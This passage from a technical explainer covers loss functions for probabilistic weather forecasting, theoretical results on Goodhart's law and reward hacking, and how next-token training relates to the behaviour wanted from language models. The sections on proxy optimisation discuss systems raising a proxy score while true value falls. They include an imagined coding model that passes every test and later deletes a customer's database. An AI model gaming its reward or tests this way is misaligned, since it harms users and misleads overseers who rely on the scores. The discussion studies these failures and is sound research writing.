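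The resulting model, AIFS-CRPS, kept realistic detail in ten-day forecasts, while ECMWF's earlier model trained on squared error gradually lost it. The developers compared 50-member ensembles from AIFS-CRPS with those from ECMWF's physics-based system for February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better for most upper-air variables.

Outside the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had more spread than its errors warranted for several variables. Lang and colleagues think this is because its forecasts started from initial conditions that ECMWF deliberately varies more to suit the physics-based system. In the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had less spread than the physics-based ensemble, but its error was also smaller.

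The model also did worse than the physics-based system high in the atmosphere. The developers attribute this to the loss, which multiplies errors by a weight proportional to air pressure, so in the finer-resolution version an error at 50 hPa counts a twentieth as much as one at 1,000 hPa. Even with a proper score for each variable, developers still have to choose how much weight each variable gets.

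### GenCast and its successor

Google DeepMind first took a different approach with GenCast (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a diffusion model. Given the two most recent weather maps, it starts with random noise and refines it in many small steps into one possible map for 12 hours ahead. Repeating this 30 times yields a 15-day forecast, and starting again with new noise yields another ensemble member. The training loss is the squared error in removing noise at each step. As with the flow methods for restoring images, averaging in the individual steps does not blur the final result.

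GenCast's forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis were still sharp 15 days ahead, with about the right amount of variation at every scale. The average of its 50 members was blurry, much like GraphCast's single forecast. In tests on data from 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and its spread usually matched its error. An ensemble made from GraphCast by varying its starting conditions beat the physics-based ensemble on only 27% of the combinations and was consistently overconfident.

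Subich and colleagues, who devised the adjusted squared error, argue that sharp ensemble members and a well-calibrated spread are separate achievements. They cite an ensemble of 29 separately trained networks that was well calibrated even though each member was too smooth.

GenCast is slow because it must run its network many times for every forecast step. Its successor, FGN, needs one run per step and produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained FGN on the fair CRPS with two ensemble members, scoring each location separately. On 2023 weather, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. Its cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, though part of that gain came from its shorter time steps, which make cyclones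 easier to track.

FGN combines four networks, each about three times the size of GenCast, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. But a single-network version with GenCast's width and depth still did better than GenCast on almost everything. Training on the CRPS can therefore compete with diffusion, though the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Rain in two towns

Suppose two towns on the same river each have a 30% chance of getting 10 mm of rain and otherwise stay dry, and the river floods only if both get rain. Rain always falls on both towns or neither, so the chance of a flood is 30%. A forecaster who treats the towns as independent would put it at 9%, and one who thinks rain can fall on only one town at a time would put it at zero. Both forecasters are correct about each town separately, so if the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is calculated one town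 at a time, they score the same as a forecaster who gets the flood risk right.

| Forecast | Chance of flood | CRPS, sum of both towns | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in both towns or neither (true) | 30% | 4.2 | 2.97 |
| Independent | 9% | 4.2 | 3.49 |
| Never in both | 0% | 4.2 | 4.02 |

The energy score in the last column has the same form as the CRPS, but uses the straight-line distance between two whole maps instead of the difference between two numbers. It is strictly proper for the joint distribution. The pointwise CRPS is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast can be wrong about how locations vary together and still get the lowest possible loss.

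FGN's forecasts are surprisingly good given this gap. Alet and colleagues tested them on averages and maxima over regions 120 to 3,828 km wide, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on the averages and 7.5% on the maxima, although GenCast's training targets the joint distribution directly. The researchers attribute this to FGN's design. The network produces all the variation in about 87 million outputs from 32 random numbers, which it applies everywhere on the globe, so it can't easily vary the forecast for one town independently of the next. The researchers speculate that the easiest way to get every location right is to learn how locations really vary together, but they don't claim that this is guaranteed. Some humidity maps contain honeycomb patterns, possibly because so few random numbers force false correlations between nearby points.

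ECMWF has tried changing the loss instead. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, demonstrate the problem with sine waves in random positions. The distribution of values at any one point is the same for every wavelength, so forecasts with the right and wrong wavelengths get equally good pointwise CRPS. When they split the waves into three ranges of scale and scored each separately, the right wavelength scored best.

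AIFS-CRPS was then trained with a two-scale loss, which scores a smoothed version of each map and the remaining detail separately. Its accuracy was virtually identical to the original model's. The original model had produced too much small-scale variation, the opposite of blurring, and its pressure contours were visibly wobbly. The new loss removed much of this excess variation.

In a preliminary study, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared the CRPS with two energy scores on a coarser model. The first energy score treated the whole globe as a single map. The second scored each grid point together with its 16 nearest neighbours. This neighbourhood score is more sensitive to local patterns but can miss connections between distant places, so they added a small amount of the global score to it. Overall accuracy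 was similar. In the tropics, the neighbourhood score did somewhat better than the CRPS, and the global score did somewhat worse.

They also tested variogram scores, which compare the differences between neighbouring points. In the river example, the two towns always have equal rainfall, so a forecast of rain in only one of them would score badly. But adding 5 mm to the forecast for both towns would leave the score unchanged, so developers need to combine variogram scores with a score for the amounts. Every loss that explicitly accounted for scale made the variation in the maps more realistic. However, all these losses scored each variable separately, so none directly penalised a mismatch between, say, pressure and wind.

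### Why extremes can stay miscalibrated

Even for a single location, training on a strictly proper score leads to the true distribution only if the model can represent that distribution and has enough training data. Otherwise the model with the lowest loss is an approximation, and different proper scores lead to different approximations.

*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two imperfect forecasts of a simulated quantity. The first is calibrated overall, meaning that outcomes fall below its 10% quantile 10% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The second is calibrated only for the highest 5% or so of outcomes. The mixture of the two with the lowest log loss gives the first a weight of 72%. Its log loss is 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone, but the mixture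 is calibrated neither overall nor for high outcomes.

They then studied forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations, defining an extreme as a wind above 12.5 m/s, roughly the top 2.5% of observations. To be calibrated for extremes, a model must forecast them as often as they occur and give the right distribution of speeds above the threshold. They used the CRPS to train a simple linear model, a neural network that outputs a bell-shaped distribution cut off at zero, and a more flexible network that generates samples. All three were reasonably well calibrated overall but not for extremes.

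More flexibility did not solve the problem. The researchers trained each kind of network 100 times with different random starting points. The runs had nearly identical CRPS values, but their calibration for extremes varied widely. Some of the networks that predicted bell-shaped distributions were reasonably well calibrated and others very badly, while all 100 of the sample-generating networks were miscalibrated. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing from CRPS about which of these runs were better calibrated for dangerous winds.

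### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on the days when an extreme event happened rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. Suppose 10 mm of rain counts as extreme, and 10 mm falls on 30% of days and none on the rest. An honest forecaster gives a 30% chance of 10 mm every day, while an alarmist always predicts 10 mm. On wet days, the honest forecaster has a CRPS of 4.9 and the alarmist has a perfect score of zero. Over all days, the honest forecaster averages 2.1 and the alarmist 7, where lower is better. Lerch and colleagues analyse this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

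Giving extreme days more weight has the same effect in milder form. If the true chance of rain is 30% and each wet day counts ten times, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating 81%. The formula is the same as for the weighted log loss on X-rays. There, the inflated probability could still lead to the right decision, but here the public would read it as the actual chance of rain. Multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper.

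Developers can instead weight the thresholds. The CRPS equals the Brier score for the event "more than z mm", added up over every threshold z. Counting only the thresholds above 5 mm gives a threshold-weighted CRPS, which still includes every day and so penalises false alarms. On the rain days, it averages 1.05 for the honest forecaster, 1.5 for a flat forecast of zero and 3.5 for the alarmist.

Lerch and colleagues doubted that such weighted scores are more useful than ordinary ones for comparing forecasts. A reply, *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016), shows that weighted scores can be more useful, for example when a forecast is good in the range of interest and poor elsewhere. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a similar remedy for single-value forecasts, using losses that emphasise extremes but still average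 over all events.

### Training with extra weight on extremes

Wessel and colleagues tested two additions to the CRPS in training: the threshold-weighted CRPS for winds above 12.5 m/s, and a direct penalty for miscalibration above that speed. The table shows the change relative to training on the CRPS alone, with both additions multiplied by 5. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Model | Addition to the loss | CRPS | Overall calibration | Calibration for extremes |
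|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Linear | Direct penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Bell-shaped network | Weighted CRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Bell-shaped network | Direct penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
| Sample-generating network | Weighted CRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |
| Sample-generating network | Direct penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |

The 187% deterioration is relative to the linear model's overall miscalibration, which was small to begin with. In absolute terms, the model's overall calibration worsened by less than its calibration for extremes improved. Even so, the weighted CRPS looks like the better choice in these tests, since it brought most of the benefit and did little harm. The direct penalty measures only calibration, so it doesn't reward a forecast for distinguishing windy days from calm ones.

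Both additions also made calibration for extremes more consistent across repeated training runs. They helped most where the original network was badly miscalibrated, and slightly harmed some networks that were already well calibrated. A wind at the 12.5 m/s threshold makes an umbrella hard to use but is much weaker than the storms that bring down trees. Wessel and colleagues wanted a higher threshold, but the data contained too few stronger winds.

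## What theory says about optimising a proxy harder

A developer who can write down the goal can work out where a loss leads, as with the rain forecasts. When nobody has a formula for the goal, theorists use a much simpler picture of how a candidate's proxy score M relates to its true quality G:

M = G + ξ

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, apply this to research papers and strategic plans as well as to the parameters of a neural network. Optimising M harder means keeping a smaller share of the candidates, those with the highest M. The question is what happens to the average G of the ones that remain.

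This analysis applies to any training method because it ignores how the method works. It treats optimisation as selection from a fixed pool of candidates, whereas gradient descent updates a model step by step. The results therefore show what a high proxy score implies about quality, but they don't predict what a particular training run will do.

### Normally distributed errors

Suppose a candidate's score M is the sum of its quality G and luck ξ, which are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a candidate scores 4, the best estimate is that G and ξ each contributed 2, because they have the same distribution. The same equal split applies to any score, so on average G rises by half of any increase in M.

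| Candidates kept | Average M | Average G | Correlation of M and G among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |
| Top one in a million | 7.00 | 3.50 | 0.19 |

The score overstates progress by a factor of two, but raising the threshold always raises G. The falling correlation in the last column is mostly not a concern, because the candidates that survive a strict selection all have similar scores and luck accounts for most of the remaining differences between them.

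If the variances differ, G's share of each gain is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(ξ)), so a less noisy proxy exaggerates less. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also allow G and ξ to depend on each other. Write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance, which is positive if better candidates tend to have larger errors in their favour. At high thresholds, G's share becomes

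(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the share is 0.80 when c is zero and 0.68 when c is 0.4. When c is −0.4, the share is 1.33, so the best-scoring candidates are better than their scores suggest. In this case, good candidates tend to receive scores that are too low, so one that still scores highly must be very good.

If c is below −a, the share is negative and selecting on M makes G worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that G varies more than ξ. Such a proxy would be fairly easy to detect, because M and G would be negatively correlated among ordinary candidates too.

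### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. A bug that rarely produces an enormous score could give ξ a heavy tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal G spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the discrepancy ξ between G and the proxy M follows a power law. For example, if ξ is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.1/x)³, the average discrepancy is only 0.15 and the correlation between M and G is 0.96, so M looks like an excellent proxy.

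| Candidates kept | Average M | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Top 8% | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 1.41 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.12 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.79 | 0.61 |
| Top one in a million | 15.5 | 0.53 |

The average G peaks when around the top 8% are selected, then declines as selection becomes stricter. Once the threshold m is above 1.1, the average G is m/(2m − 1), which falls towards 0.5, the average before any selection, as m increases.

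To score at least 1.1, a perfect candidate (G = 1) needs an error of at least 0.1, which it always has, while a worthless one (G = 0) needs an error of at least 1.1. The perfect candidate is therefore 1,331 times as likely to reach that score. To score at least 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the perfect candidate is only 1.37 times as likely to get there. At 100 the ratio is 1.03, so a score that high barely distinguishes them.

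This ratio keeps growing as the threshold rises if the errors are normally distributed, so selection keeps working, but it is constant if they are exponential. With exponential errors that average 0.1, G reaches 0.90 and stays there for every threshold above 1.

In the power-law case, M and G also become negatively correlated among the top candidates. Candidates of quality g that pass a high threshold m have an average score of m + (m − g)/2. Worse candidates need larger errors to pass, and under a power law a larger minimum error also means a larger average overshoot.

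The same pattern holds beyond these formulas. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average G returns to its starting value for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided they are independent of G and have a sufficiently heavier tail than G. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and G has no upper limit, the average G rises without limit. The paper also shows that heavy-tailed errors can defeat the common safeguard of penalising a model for moving far from its starting point.

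G can also have a heavy tail, for instance if a few candidates are far better than the rest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when both G and ξ follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, an extreme score mostly reflects quality, and the correlation between the score and G among top candidates approaches 1. If ξ has a much heavier tail, that correlation turns negative.

### "Weak", "strong" and "benign" Goodhart

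Researchers name these outcomes after Goodhart's law, but not consistently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify them by the correlation between M and G among the selected candidates, while Majka and El-Mhamdi mainly use the average G.

| Name | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | (no separate definition) | Correlation stays positive, average G approaches its maximum |
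| Benign | (not used) | Correlation falls to zero, average G still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation near zero | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation negative | Average G falls to its minimum |

The power-law example is "strong" under the 2024 definition because the correlation turns negative, but only "weak" under the 2025 definition because the average G returns to 0.5 rather than falling to 0. Normally distributed errors give a very weak Goodhart effect in the 2024 paper and a benign one in the 2025 paper.

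Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise the known results in a table, which uses their own definitions:

| Assumption | Tail of G | Heavy-tailed ξ | Light-tailed ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| G and ξ independent | Heavy | Depends on the relative shape of the tails | No Goodhart |
| G and ξ independent | Light | Weak, worse with a heavier tail | Benign |
| Independence not assumed | Heavy | Open | Open |
| Independence not assumed | Light | Strong, worse with a lighter tail | Benign |

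The last row is more general than the proofs support. The benign result is proved for jointly normal G and ξ, and the strong result comes from a single constructed family of examples.

In that construction, G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and worse candidates tend to have larger errors. When the probability density of ξ falls as 1/x², candidates that score above 100 have an average G of about 0.01. When it falls as 1/x³, a lighter tail, their average G is about 0.0001. The lighter tail lowers the average more because an extreme error then requires an even worse candidate. This result is specific to the construction, so the table doesn't show that light tails are harmful in general.

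El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The errors have mean zero and the same variance at every level of G, so these two statistics don't distinguish good candidates from bad ones. But the tail of the error distribution is slightly heavier for worse candidates, and selecting harder on M eventually drives the average G of the selected candidates to minus infinity.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown. Versions of the algorithm differ only in how far they move after each response from the user. The developer's measure captures the user's original taste correctly but underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 versions, the proxy M and the goal G had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest M scored 61,099 on M but only 986 on G, while the highest G of any version was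 56,539. They don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a feedback loop can produce a heavy-tailed discrepancy without anyone building one in.

### Proxies that leave something out

Treating ξ as random misses a common kind of error, in which the designer leaves out something that matters because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the proxy includes only some of them.

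Their example is a recommender system whose total value is the sum of four attributes, which are ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of ad revenue and engagement quality, and 6 units each of content diversity and community well-being. The table shows one path it might take.

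| Ad revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare resources, which does no harm. It then takes resources from diversity and well-being, which still raises overall value while those are plentiful. Past the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy lowers overall value, which ends up below where it started.

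The damage here stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero does not raise the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns unbounded damage. Under their conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute will end with value below any chosen level, however low, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The theorem assumes that more of any attribute is always better and always uses up some of the shared resource. It also requires compactness, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. For instance, it holds if the value an attribute adds per unit of resource shrinks to zero as the attribute grows, each attribute contributes separately to total value and total resource use, and one more unit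 of an attribute always uses at least some positive minimum of the resource.

An example with two attributes shows the effect. Suppose an amount s of either attribute is worth 1 − e^(−s), and the two amounts can add up to at most 2. With 1 unit of each, the total value is 1.26. If the proxy counts only the first attribute, the system moves to 3 and −1, worth −0.77, then to 5 and −3, worth −18.1, and the total keeps falling without limit. If each unit were instead always worth 1, moving units between attributes would leave the total at 2. Whether omitting an attribute from the proxy is ruinous therefore also depends on diminishing returns.

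Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine what happens when they relax the assumption of a fixed proxy and an unrestricted system:

- If the system must leave the omitted attributes as it found them, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example it would stop at 19.5, just short of the best possible value. But the designers would have to protect a long list of things they may never have thought of.
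- If people can change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals, the worst case is still bad. A system could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacts, so the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once.
- If the system also never wastes resources, regular updates do guarantee improvement. The designers optimise the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, and choose again as conditions change. In the example, ad revenue and engagement quality are the right choice until all four attributes reach 5.
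- Combining updates with protection for whatever the current proxy omits leads all the way to the best state. The designers then put the attributes that matter most and least in the proxy, so that the system trades one for the other.

The last two results also assume that the system changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and that the designers know which attributes matter most at each moment. Knowing this already requires some measurement of G.

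### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for a proxy so good that improving it can never make things worse. They work with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is its rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the reward that policy π can expect to collect in total. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

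J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Otherwise they are unhackable, and no switch of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because the kitchen, the only room it leaves out, is worth no more than either room it counts.

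That holds only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can also decide by coin toss, a policy that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else has an expected 0.5 points on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. They prove that when the system may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

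The argument is simplest if a policy can toss a biased coin at the start to choose which of two other policies to follow. Take one policy that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both. Tossing a coin between them can give any expected reward from worst to best, depending on the odds. For any other policy, some odds match its expected proxy reward and some match its expected true reward. If these odds differ, odds halfway between them give a higher expected value than the policy on one reward and a lower value on the other, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. For an unhackable pair, the odds must therefore be the same for every policy, which means both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

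Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help. However, a finite list of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking, provided the policies don't all behave alike. The deterministic cleaning robot, which has eight policies, is an example.

A proxy can be hackable without being harmful to optimise. In the example with normal errors, M and G rank a quarter of random pairs of candidates in opposite orders, yet selecting harder on M raises the average G without limit. Skalse and colleagues say their own definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, and training is unlikely to find such policies. Their example is a robot that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes.

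Later work has tried to make the idea of unhackability more usable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the original definition as too restrictive and argues for one that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and sets a threshold for how low the true reward may fall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the original definition but proves unhackability only between a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. This guarantee is much narrower, but it covers the comparison a developer is most likely to care about.

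### When to stop

If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, selecting harder on the proxy never lowers the average true objective, G. If the errors follow a power law, or the proxy omits relevant attributes, G peaks and then falls, so a developer should stop early. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward first rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. The share of candidates the developer keeps should be at least ε, the standard deviation of ξ divided by that of G. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, ε is about 0.48, so the developer should keep at least roughly the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the developer can keep only the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

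In the power-law example, ε is 0.3. Stopping at the top 30% gives an average G of 0.84, compared with 0.92 at the peak. The rule is too cautious here, but it loses only 0.08 in average G, whereas continuing to the top one in a million would lose about 0.4.

Normally distributed errors allow much harder optimisation at the same correlations. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that M and G stay usefully correlated down to a selected share of about e^(−1/(2ε²)), which for a correlation of 0.99 is one candidate in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is therefore a poor guide to when to stop optimising, because that depends on the tail.

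Watching for the first decline in G isn't reliable either. For log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, numerical calculations suggest that G can rise, fall and then rise again to a higher peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have not proved this and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

Combining several proxies may help. If their errors are independent, averaging them reduces the typical error, but the average still has as heavy a tail as the heaviest-tailed proxy. The median is more robust. In the power-law example, a single proxy has an error above 1 for about one in 1,000 candidates, while the median of three such proxies with independent errors does so for about three in a million. The median would lose this advantage if the proxies had large errors on the same candidates.

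Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance and that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. The theorems support the first claim better than the second, because they show that the outcome depends on the tails and on how errors relate to quality, but not which combination is typical.

Finding out is hard because ξ is M − G, so measuring it requires measuring G. Suppose a developer pays experts to assess G for 1,000 random candidates in the power-law example. There is a 37% chance that none of them has an error above 1, yet every candidate in the top 0.01% has an error above 1.7. Assessing the highest scorers would be more informative, but the experts would then have to recognise poor quality in the candidates that look best on the proxy.

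Kwa and colleagues try to avoid this problem by examining the tail of M, which anyone can measure. They studied two reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score text. In one test, they scored 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, and in others 30,000 strings of random text. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They take this as a strong indication that the errors are light-tailed too. They concede that G and ξ could both have heavy tails that cancel out in M, but think this would be unusual. They also say that their reassuring theorems require errors to be independent of quality, which is probably not true in practice.

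El-Mhamdi and Hoang think such cancellation may well happen in practice. If G has a long tail of disasters that the score doesn't register, ξ has a matching tail of large positive errors, and M looks ordinary. This seems a real possibility wherever the score has a ceiling. For example, a coding model that passes every test and later deletes a customer's database has an M of 100% and a very large ξ, but a plot of test scores would show nothing unusual.

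## Next-token training and the behaviour wanted from language models

Developers want language models to give useful and truthful answers, but they have no formula for usefulness or truth. They begin with a proxy they can calculate exactly, which is how well the model predicts text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which developers adapt in later stages to answer questions and follow instructions.

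Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss there is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average over all positions is the cross-entropy, which is the same log loss used for the rain forecasts, applied here to tokens.

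If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 50% and 20%, its losses on them are 0.69 and 1.61. These add up to 2.30, which is −ln 0.1, and 0.1 is the probability the model gave the pair. Minimising the total loss on a passage is therefore the same as maximising its probability.

### Reproducing the text, errors included

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so expected loss is lowest when the model gives each token a probability equal to how often it follows the preceding text in the training data. Suppose 80% of the training texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". A model that gives these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.50 on the next token. A model that gives 99% to "Canberra", the correct answer, and 1% to "Sydney" has a higher expected loss of 0.93.

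This is loss misspecification in the strict sense, because more data and better training only bring the model closer to 80% and 20%. The proportions depend on the preceding text, so the best model may give "Sydney" less probability in an encyclopedia article than in a careless forum post. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models repeated errors from their training data, and adds that later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

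Training with log loss keeps "Canberra" and "Sydney" as separate options, whereas squared error would average the possibilities into one output. When the model writes, software usually samples one of the options according to its probability. The resulting sentence is always fluent but is wrong one time in five, much like the posterior sampler that drew a sharp lesion on 10% of scans. Software can instead pick the most likely token every time, which gives "Canberra" here but repeats a misconception wherever most of the training text contains it.

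### When a lower loss gives a worse final model

Developers usually choose pretraining settings by the loss on held-out text. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether the base model with the lowest loss also does best after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task). They varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and is usually 0.1.

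Their clearest counterexample is OLMo-2-1B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens. The table compares three versions of the model, which they fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems in areas such as mathematics and medicine.

| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning | Reasoning after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% | Worst of the three |
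| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% | Best |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% | Better than at 0.1 |

The gap in loss means that the last version gave the correct token about 9% less probability than the first, on average (by the geometric mean). It also did worse on five standard benchmarks before fine-tuning, but overtook the first version afterwards.

In shorter runs, with 20 training tokens per parameter, three of the four models had their lowest loss at a weight decay of 0.5 or 0.6, but all four did best on the reasoning tasks at 1.0. Lower loss still tended to go with better final results, but it did not reliably identify the best model.

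The loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, whereas fine-tuning starts from its parameters. If two models gave identical probabilities for every text, any loss calculated from those probabilities would be the same for both, but they could still adapt differently. Han and colleagues found that stronger weight decay reduced overfitting and made it easier for a simple classifier to identify a text's topic and sentiment from the model's internal activity. They describe the link between these changes and better adaptation as only a correlation.

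The evidence comes from models of up to 4 billion parameters. Only four versions of OLMo-2-1B had the long training run, and the one with weight decay 0.1 came from an earlier project. Han and colleagues say that in far larger models with very long training, a much lower loss may matter more than adaptability.

Sagawa and Kojima (2026) report a similar case from chemistry in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* They trained models to fill in hidden tokens in written descriptions of molecules, then tested how well the models predicted molecular properties on 36 tasks. In one run of four passes through the data, the loss kept falling, but performance on the tasks peaked before the end of the first pass. When they froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top, lower pretraining loss was associated with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.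 Making the model larger usually improved both the loss and the results.

### Coverage

Much of the later training of language models uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training raises the probability of the ones that score well. If the model almost never writes a good answer, training has little to reinforce. A base model therefore needs to give good answers some probability, though not necessarily a high one.

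Log loss does not directly measure how many problems a model can solve when it is allowed many attempts. Suppose 100 problems each have one correct answer. Model A gives that answer a probability of 100% on 90 problems and about one in ten trillion (e⁻³⁰) on the other ten. Model B gives it 1% on every problem. A has the lower average loss, 3.0 against 4.6, and solves 90% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 1% for B. But with 1,000 attempts per problem, A still solves 90% and B solves almost all of them.

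Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure that captures the difference:

Cov_N = probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the training distribution, p(y | x) is its probability in that distribution and q(y | x) is its probability under the model. Cov_N is the share of these responses that are at least N times rarer under the model than in the training distribution, so a low value means good coverage. In the example, Cov_1000 is 10% for A and zero for B. The researchers prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a scorer keeps the best.

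Coverage and log loss are both statistics of ln(p/q). Its average is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and here it equals the amount by which the model's expected log loss exceeds the minimum. Cov_N is the probability that ln(p/q) reaches ln N. The two are linked by the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

This bound is often too loose to be useful because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. An excess loss of 0.01 per token becomes a KL of 10 over 1,000 tokens. The bound then guarantees a Cov_N of at most 10% only with about 10⁴⁴ attempts.

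Coverage can improve much faster than that as training data grow, because a few missed responses can make the average huge while adding little to the share. Suppose one response has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model trains on 500 examples. The response has a 61% chance of never appearing, and if it never appears, the model with the lowest training loss gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1% for any N of 2 or more.

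The form of log loss also helps coverage. If a model gives a training response at most 1/N of its true probability, its loss on that response is at least ln N higher than the true distribution's. A model that does this to many training responses therefore cannot have the lowest training loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues use this to bound Cov_N for the model with the lowest training loss in its family. The bound assumes that the family contains the true distribution, and it does not depend explicitly on response length. They also prove that, for simplified linear models, coverage can worsen with response length after one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and that rescaling the updates removes this dependence.

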